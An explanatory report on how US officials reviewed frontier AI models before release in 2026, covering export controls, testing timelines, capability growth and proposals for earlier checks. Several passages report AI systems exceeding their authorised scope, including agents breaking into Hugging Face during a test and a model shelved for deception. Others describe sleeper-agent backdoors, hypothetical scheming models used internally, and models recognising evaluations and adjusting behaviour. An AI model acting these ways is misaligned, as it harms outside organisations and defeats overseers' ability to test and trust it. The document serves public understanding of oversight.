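OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned release. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked that officials approve each customer. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that it would need approval for each customer. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

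On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the strongest version had found bugs in two web browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. The company added that this kind of approval process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

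CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

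The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI had seen its main rival lose its best models two weeks before. That July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes its title from this combination of voluntary requests and an implied threat.

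### A secret framework and a public accord

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the administration finished the framework required by the June order on time. It did so a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Participation is voluntary. The administration did not publish the framework, and several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Outside researchers therefore cannot check what the tests measure, and small developers may not know whether the tests apply to them.

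In late September OpenAI held back a model without any request from the government. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

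The review in the June order might have missed this problem because it measures how well a model can hack, and a deceptive model with modest hacking skills would fall below the threshold. It is reassuring that OpenAI found the fault and acted on it, but the public has to rely on the company to do the same next time, perhaps when a competitor is about to launch.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord had four commitments but no dates. The White House published the dates on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor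 and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

California's legislators had dropped mandatory outside audits from SB 53 a year earlier, so the accord goes further than the state law on audits. But it is weaker in that its pledges are voluntary and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

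The administration also asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AISI before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that it had reversed this decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was among the bodies that had tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The request would have left fewer people looking for faults before release, at a time when the government was telling companies to take those faults more seriously.

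The last intervention of the year concerned research. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

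In the 1970s the NSA tried to restrain academic cryptographers, but this time the results came from private companies, which had reported them to the government themselves. The request also applied at an earlier stage than anything in June, because it covered what a company does with a model internally, even if the company never sells it.

### How long each step took

The table counts from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026.

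| Date | Step | Days since the announcement | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | New testing agreements | 24–54 | No |
| About 22 May | White House withdraws the draft order | About 45 | No |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 | Not on developers |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | Yes |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 preview, limited at the government's request | 80 | No |
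| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the export controls | 84 | Ends the binding rule |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely | 93 | No |
| 1 August | Deadline for the unpublished framework | 116 | No |
| 28 September | Reuters reports the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 174 | The company's own decision |
| 29 September | White House accord | 175 | No |
| 11 October | Reported reversal on British testing | 187 | No |
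| 3 December | White House publishes the accord's deadlines | 240 | No |
| 5 December | Companies reply on cryptography | 242 | No |

The US government acted very quickly by the standards of earlier technologies. It took ten months to become aware of fission, but it had a voluntary review for AI within eight weeks of the Mythos announcement and a binding order within ten weeks.

The export letter met the definition of effective regulation while it was in force, because it was binding and the department could enforce it with criminal and civil penalties. For Fable, the margin was −3 days. GPT-5.6 has no margin because officials examined it before release without a binding rule.

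The Commerce Department could move this fast because it already had a law to use, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide and Italy's privacy regulator did with ChatGPT. But the law Kelsey used set out in advance what every company had to prove. The June letter went privately to one company, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

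The US government imposed controls on Fable after its release, though it had time to act earlier. Government testers had worked on the model's safeguards in the weeks before, and Anthropic says officials knew the launch date. But officials had no agreed view of how bad a jailbreak must be before the state should act. When Anthropic got its models back, it admitted that the whole industry lacked such a standard and proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure, but nobody had agreed on the scale in June.

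## How much time does an AI model leave between its creation and its release?

Government testers could work on Fable 5 before its launch because Anthropic had the model working some weeks before selling it. Companies rarely announce when a model first works, so outsiders must estimate this interval from researchers' accounts and from system cards, the reports companies publish with new models.

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck from the research group Redwood Research, gives two of the longer intervals. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. Buck dates o1 from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed.

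The dates for the later models come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published statements with Claude and then spot-checked. For those models, the first date is the day an outside tester received a version or began testing it, so the real interval between creation and release was longer.

| Model | Existed by | Released | Interval | Time outside testers had |
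|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | Not published |
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | METR: 6 days with o1-preview |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 4 weeks | METR: 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days | AISI: under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | AISI: 8 days; CAISI: a week |
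| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: a week |

Companies seem to release models sooner than they did in 2023, but the table exaggerates the change. GPT-4's seven months include all the post-training that turned it into a product, while the twelve days for Claude Opus 4.6 are counted from when a tester received a nearly finished version. Measured from the end of pre-training, which Anthropic hasn't dated, the interval for Opus 4.6 might be months longer. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) says that the models behind the best-known chatbots each spend months inside the company before release. Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. Both can be right, since the training and testing take months.

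More recently, by Buck's account, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, which puts the start of internal use in early March 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5, a later model from the same family, to the public on 9 June. Companies keep some other models internal for longer. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months.

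### How little of that time outside testers get

OpenAI had been working on o1 for about ten months when it released the model, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access to o1-preview for only six days. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The testers of GPT-4o had more time in 2024, about two and a half months before the launch, though they were working on unfinished versions for part of it.

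These windows are short by the standards that the industry and its regulators have set. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of the most serious risks. AISI had three working days to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. A full 30-day review under the June 2026 executive order would give evaluators about 21 working days, just enough to meet the EU guideline.

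METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The testers first have to connect to the new model, work out how it behaves and choose the software that lets it use tools. They then start about 1,000 runs. This should take a day, but runs often fail and need restarting. Afterwards, several people check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

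A tester with too little time may not reach a verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed to develop would have taken too long.

The published figures may not be typical, because miclchen could list only companies that disclosed a duration and found almost nothing for Google. A tester who receives a model a week before launch may have less than a week to test it, because the company needs the results in time to act on them.

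### Why competition shortens the interval, and when it may not

A company earns nothing from a finished model while holding it back, and a rival may soon release a better one. Buck argues that OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because it was well ahead, and that it probably couldn't wait that long now. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, a company that waited seven months would be more than two models behind when it released its own.

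A company that is clearly ahead has less reason to sell access to its best model if the model is good at AI research. It can gain more by using the model to build the next one, and selling access would help its competitors do the same. Delaney and Acharya give a modest early example from Google, whose engineers use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Selling access also lets customers copy some of the model's abilities through distillation.

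When AI companies are in a close race, governments have little time to examine each model before its release. A company that is far ahead might leave them plenty of time but not tell them that there is a model to examine. Buck guesses that, for safety purposes, working inside a leading AI company is currently about as useful as seeing two and a half months into the future, and company staff gave Buck similar estimates. Buck expects this advantage to shrink while competition is close, then perhaps to grow much larger once AI speeds up research. Officials with no contacts in the industry are presumably further behind than Buck, who hears a good deal from employees.

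### How far AI advances during a review

A month's review is a more significant delay for AI than for a bridge or a drug because AI changes faster. METR measures the pace with what it calls a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model try the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for tasks of each length, measured by how long they take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

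GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could by then do tasks of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. A time horizon that doubles every *T* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* days. With *T* at about 110 days, it would grow by a factor of 2^(30/110), or about 1.2, during a 30-day review.

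The table shows this calculation for the 30-day review in the June order, the 90-day review in the earlier draft, and a law that takes two years to pass. It also uses two slower rates that METR (2026) estimated in January, one from models released since 2023 and one from its full record since 2019.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
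| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | About 100 times | About 48 times | About 13 times |

The multiples describe how far the best models elsewhere advance while officials examine a model that stays the same. If the longest horizon is 27 hours when a review begins, it is about 33 hours after 30 days and about 48 hours after 90. Over two years at the fastest rate, it would reach about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so legislators might be finishing a law written for systems that nobody uses any more.

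The choice of rate barely affects the result for a 30-day review, but it changes the result for a two-year law about eightfold. Two years is also a long time to extrapolate a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people took to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. The longest horizons were especially uncertain in early 2026, when METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

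A bigger doubt is whether the trend holds outside METR's tasks, which are self-contained and easy to mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. METR itself recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model that arrives two years from now may therefore be much less than 100 times ahead on messy work.

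A model whose time horizon doubles does not necessarily become twice as likely to cause a disaster. The longer horizon may indicate almost nothing about its abilities in biology, which METR's tasks hardly cover. Even within software, equal multiples of the time horizon do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Harm also depends on who can use a model and what its safeguards block, so a new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous overnight without changing its time horizon.

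### How soon other developers catch up

When a government holds back one company's model, competitors can still release theirs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached its first customers less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Officials could at least contact OpenAI directly, but they have much less influence over foreign developers of open-weight models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

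Other measures give different lags. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, the subject of the government's interventions in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

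Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train on the questions or on similar ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. All these figures are also measured from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case imitators are further behind the frontier.

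Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the two models under export controls in June 2026, gives a rough test of how much time a ban would have gained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi and Mythos did about equally well on three new simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking ability, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Even if the American controls had lasted, a model of similar hacking ability would have been free to download within five months.

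This assumes that Moonshot did not need Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5 to build Kimi. Buck thinks developers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation. If so, delaying a model's release also delays the developers who would have distilled that model. Nobody has published enough about how these models are trained to show how large the effect is.

Five months can still be useful. The partners in Anthropic's restricted preview were using their time to repair flaws, and AISI regards the gap as advance notice of when attackers will have the same abilities without the safeguards. But a hold that also keeps the model from defenders uses up some of that notice. If it applied to everyone, a 90-day hold would use up nearly half of a six- or seven-month lag in cybersecurity, and almost all of Raschka's 93 days.

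An open-weight developer can also leave a short interval before a release becomes irreversible. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outsiders had twelve days to test the model while Moonshot could still withdraw it, although no American or British official could have forced Moonshot to do so.

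### How a model can cause harm before release

An AI model can cause several kinds of harm before any customer gets it, although the discussion so far assumes that the danger starts at release. For example, a model that can break into computers can do so from inside the company that built it.

Theft is one risk in the period before release. Delaney and Acharya point out that a rival who waits to steal a model until its release will always be behind, so a state that wants to catch up has most reason to steal an internal model. They cite a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, on which the fifth should withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. Internal models can also be exposed by accident, as in July 2025, when a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of those belonging to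 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A thief who copied a model's weights would have it without the safeguards on the public version.

An intruder could tamper with a model instead of stealing it. Researchers showed in 2024 that they could train a "sleeper agent", a model that passes safety tests but misbehaves when given a particular trigger. A company that used such a model to help train later models might pass the fault on to them.

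Automated AI research could cause harm even without an intruder. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and Kwon and Casper describe this internal use as upstream of everything the public later gets. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but lacked decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that AI capabilities in general were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a company's progress doubles in speed, a regulator three months behind misses as much progress as one six months behind did before.

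Apollo Research's primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two dangers, neither of which anyone has seen happen. Its main concern is that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model for this work, meaning one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could gain access to more computers and influence its successors without anyone noticing. The second danger is that the model does what it is told and the company quietly gains enough power over the economy or the state to threaten democracy.

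Agents that act without close supervision have caused harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an official review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### What the laws require for internal models

American drug law had a similar gap until 1962, because it covered sales but not experiments. The newer AI laws do cover internal use to some extent, as Kwon and Casper show, but more weakly than they cover release.

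Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a system for its "own use" has put it into service, which probably brings most internal models within the law. The code of practice calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. Before then, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures, along with reports of any serious incidents.

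California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every quarter. Developers must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on it. The summaries need not include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

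An internal model can change a lot in three months. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools in February. By March the model may have very different abilities, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose until the next summary. Public models change less often, partly because customers dislike frequent changes to a product they depend on.

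A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Its ban on deploying a noncompliant model would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. Officials would also need to know which developers to ask, and they might have no reason to ask a company that had a powerful model but never sold it.

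### Proposals to check models earlier

An official could examine a model during training, before the company starts to use it, or at intervals while it is in use. The earliest of these points is the easiest to define because training consumes a measurable amount of computing power, which the EU's notification rule already relies on. Such a notice indicates how large a model is, but officials can learn what it can do only by testing versions of it as training goes on. OpenAI let outsiders do this with GPT-4o, which meant that some of what they tested differed from what the public got.

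*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that companies test a model for scheming before staff can rely on it, and decide in advance who can use it and for what. One internal body would decide on internal deployments and another would monitor them. The company would also share its test results with selected government agencies before internal use began, and agree emergency plans with them. The primer addresses these recommendations to companies, so they would not bind anyone unless a government adopted them.

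Delaney and Acharya would give the state a larger role. They want the US government to require companies to disclose their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. They also want CAISI to start its tests earlier. In their view, the time between a model's creation and its release could serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the model to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did this voluntarily with its restricted preview of Mythos.

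Any such check is difficult mainly because internal use has no clear beginning. Staff try a model on a few tasks, find it useful and gradually come to depend on it. Kwon and Casper note that the same work can be both a test and a use of the model. A rule that applies from the first experiment could burden ordinary research, including safety research, but if it applies only once a company depends on the model, the company may already have taken most of the risk.

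Repeated checks would deal better with gradual change, but METR needs one to two weeks for a single evaluation, so it could not keep up with a model that its developer retrains daily. A regulator could require retesting only after large changes, such as new tools or much more computing power, as the EU's code partly does. Companies would still be the first to judge whether a change was large.

Earlier access also conflicts with security, since each outside tester who can reach an internal model creates another way for it to be stolen. Nuclear regulators handle a comparable problem by keeping inspectors on site, where they can see the monitoring data without taking it away. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine a company's internal use of AI, but the public version was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America.

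The attack on Hugging Face raises a harder problem for checks before internal use. Someone has to run a model to find out whether it is safe to use, and the OpenAI agents did their damage during such a test. A rule for this stage would have to cover how securely a company isolates the models it tests, much as the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA covered containment in laboratories.

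## Would a government know in time that a model is dangerous?

Early access to a model helps a government only if its officials find out that the model is dangerous, believe it and act on it. Past governments have failed at each step. Nobody detected the danger of CFCs for about forty years after they went on sale. In 2016 the White House had heard the warnings about superintelligent AI but did not find them convincing enough to change its policy. Better evidence might have changed minds there. It would not have changed the position of Emery Hayhurst, who privately agreed with the scientists who feared leaded petrol and still argued against restricting it.

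### How a capability test works

A capability test checks whether a model can do something that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. To test for hacking, for example, an examiner sets up a computer network with known weaknesses, gives the model software tools and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and records how far it gets. The examiner repeats this many times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. Officials or the developer then compare the score with a threshold.

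If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into similar networks, unless it had seen the solution during training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the instructions may have been poor or the attempts too few. Suppose a model gets in on 2% of its attempts. An examiner who makes ten attempts will see no break-in about 82% of the time, but a criminal who makes 200 attempts will get in at least once about 98% of the time.

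A few frontier systems can also recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Apollo Research had too little time to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally, and the model often wrote that it seemed to be being tested, so Apollo did not trust its results as evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

Even an accurate test score measures only ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, which is how likely a model is to use a dangerous ability. A hacking test could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that they would leave the test to do it. A score also doesn't measure how many people will want to misuse a model, or what else they would need. Bengio and colleagues add that some faults appear only in real use.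 Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so officials cannot count on catching problems later that a test missed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on what people manage to do with a model comes from biology. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the same year, major developers released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

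*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices work in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in Massachusetts, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

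For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came in for four hours a day and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody gave them a method, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who marked the results did not know which participants had used AI.

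The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference.

The AI group did somewhat better by other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it.

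The tasks were far harder than anyone expected. The table shows the share of people expected to complete the three central tasks and the share who did.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to show much. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. The result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

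The trial's result is also a poor guide to later models. Most of the models used dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology models make fewer such errors. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial's AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

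The results came out in February 2026, two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. An eight-week trial cannot fit into a 30-day review, so officials will usually have this kind of evidence only for an older model.

### Stronger models use up the tests

A test becomes uninformative once models can do nearly everything in it. If one model completes 97 of 100 tasks and its successor completes 98, the successor might be slightly better or vastly better, and nobody can tell which without harder tasks.

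METR had this problem in early 2026, when most of the tasks it used to estimate time horizons had taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, though the range around that estimate was wide enough to be consistent with almost any view. By November, the longest horizon measured on new, harder tasks was close to her original forecast. The two sets of tasks differ, so this does not settle whether she was right to change her mind.

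Harder tasks are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task for comparison would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

Kinniment and colleagues found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR had tested on coding and optimisation, so that comparison no longer shows how much further a model can go. METR has added open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. In one, described by Newsroom America, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But a computer cannot mark such work, so METR needs experts to judge it, which is slower and leaves more room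 for disagreement.

A model that does poorly on open-ended tasks may still be good at hacking. Developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and it is usually easy to check whether an attempted break-in worked.

### The evidence dilemma

Because these tests are so hard to interpret, officials may act too early or too late, which is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe.

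Test results seldom settle whether a government should delay a model's release. Let *p* be the probability that the model would enable a disaster, *H* the harm that the delay would prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is $100 billion and *C* is $500 million, the delay is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5%. Capability tests cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance of disaster from a 1% chance, so two sensible officials could read the same results and reach opposite decisions.

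The dilemma is milder when a precaution causes little disruption and is easy to undo. The safeguards of 2025 may have been unnecessary, given how little the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained from models of that period. But a company can loosen a filter when better evidence arrives, and most customers never ask for help with a virus. Among 375 specialised biological AI tools in a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, only 3% had any safeguards.

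Officials can also believe a warning too readily, as they may have done with the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026. More testing might have narrowed the disagreement over how serious the jailbreak was, but there was no agreed standard for judging its severity.

### Will states take control early or wait for a disaster?

Some forecasters expect governments to notice the danger and take control before AI becomes too powerful for them to control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because security officials would not leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. He compared the change to early 2020, when governments did little about COVID-19 for weeks and then shut down whole countries. The experts who spoke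 of a "Three Mile Island for AI" instead expected serious rules to come only after an accident had frightened people.

Events in 2026 partly support Aschenbrenner. The government imposed export controls within ten weeks of the Mythos announcement, before any disaster. In December the NSA asked two companies to pause a whole line of research. But the Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, and the companies still own their models and decide when to release them. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not arrived, so he could still be right.

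However, officials had unusual help in noticing this danger. Anthropic told them about Mythos, and the NSA knows hacking as well as anyone. Officials might be much slower to notice a danger that a company kept quiet about or that fell outside the agency's expertise.

California's SB 53 and the June controls count against the view that governments make rules only after a disaster. Those who hold that view could reply that neither measure was serious, since the state law mostly requires disclosure and the controls lasted less than three weeks. The response to the summer's accidents fits their view better. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked outside organisations during tests. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.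 California sued OpenAI, but the federal measures that followed, a testing framework and the September accord, were both voluntary, perhaps because accidents that kill nobody are not frightening enough to prompt binding rules.

So far, when the US government has believed a model was dangerous, its main trouble has been the lack of a measured response. In June, officials went straight from persuasion to an order that shut down Anthropic's models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options in between.

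### Who does the testing

Two US government agencies test models. CAISI works under agreements with developers, and the NSA runs the classified hacking test that Executive Order 14409 created.

Taylor, who set up what is now CAISI and currently runs an AI company, thinks CAISI's founders put it in the wrong place. They assembled a consortium of more than 200 organisations, which spread useful norms on issues such as child safety and defence against biological threats. But the testers needed to work inside the AI companies, and the small team lacked the money and access to do that. Taylor writes that this gap has not closed.

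He compares the present practice, in which a tester may see a model a week before launch, to testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line. Chipmakers instead measure the wafer after each step, while they can still correct a fault.

The main problem with the NSA's review is secrecy. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, expects the review to work like a classified intelligence operation, without the public consultation of ordinary rulemaking. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may never learn the results, which the agency shares only "as appropriate". In practice, however, a developer can avoid assessment of an unreleased model by not offering it for review.

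Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones. Critics worry that this would show attackers what to evade, and he answers that people trust the government's cryptographic algorithms because they are public. The comparison works only partly, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas developers can train a model on published test questions. CAISI could avoid this problem by publishing its methods and results while keeping the questions secret.

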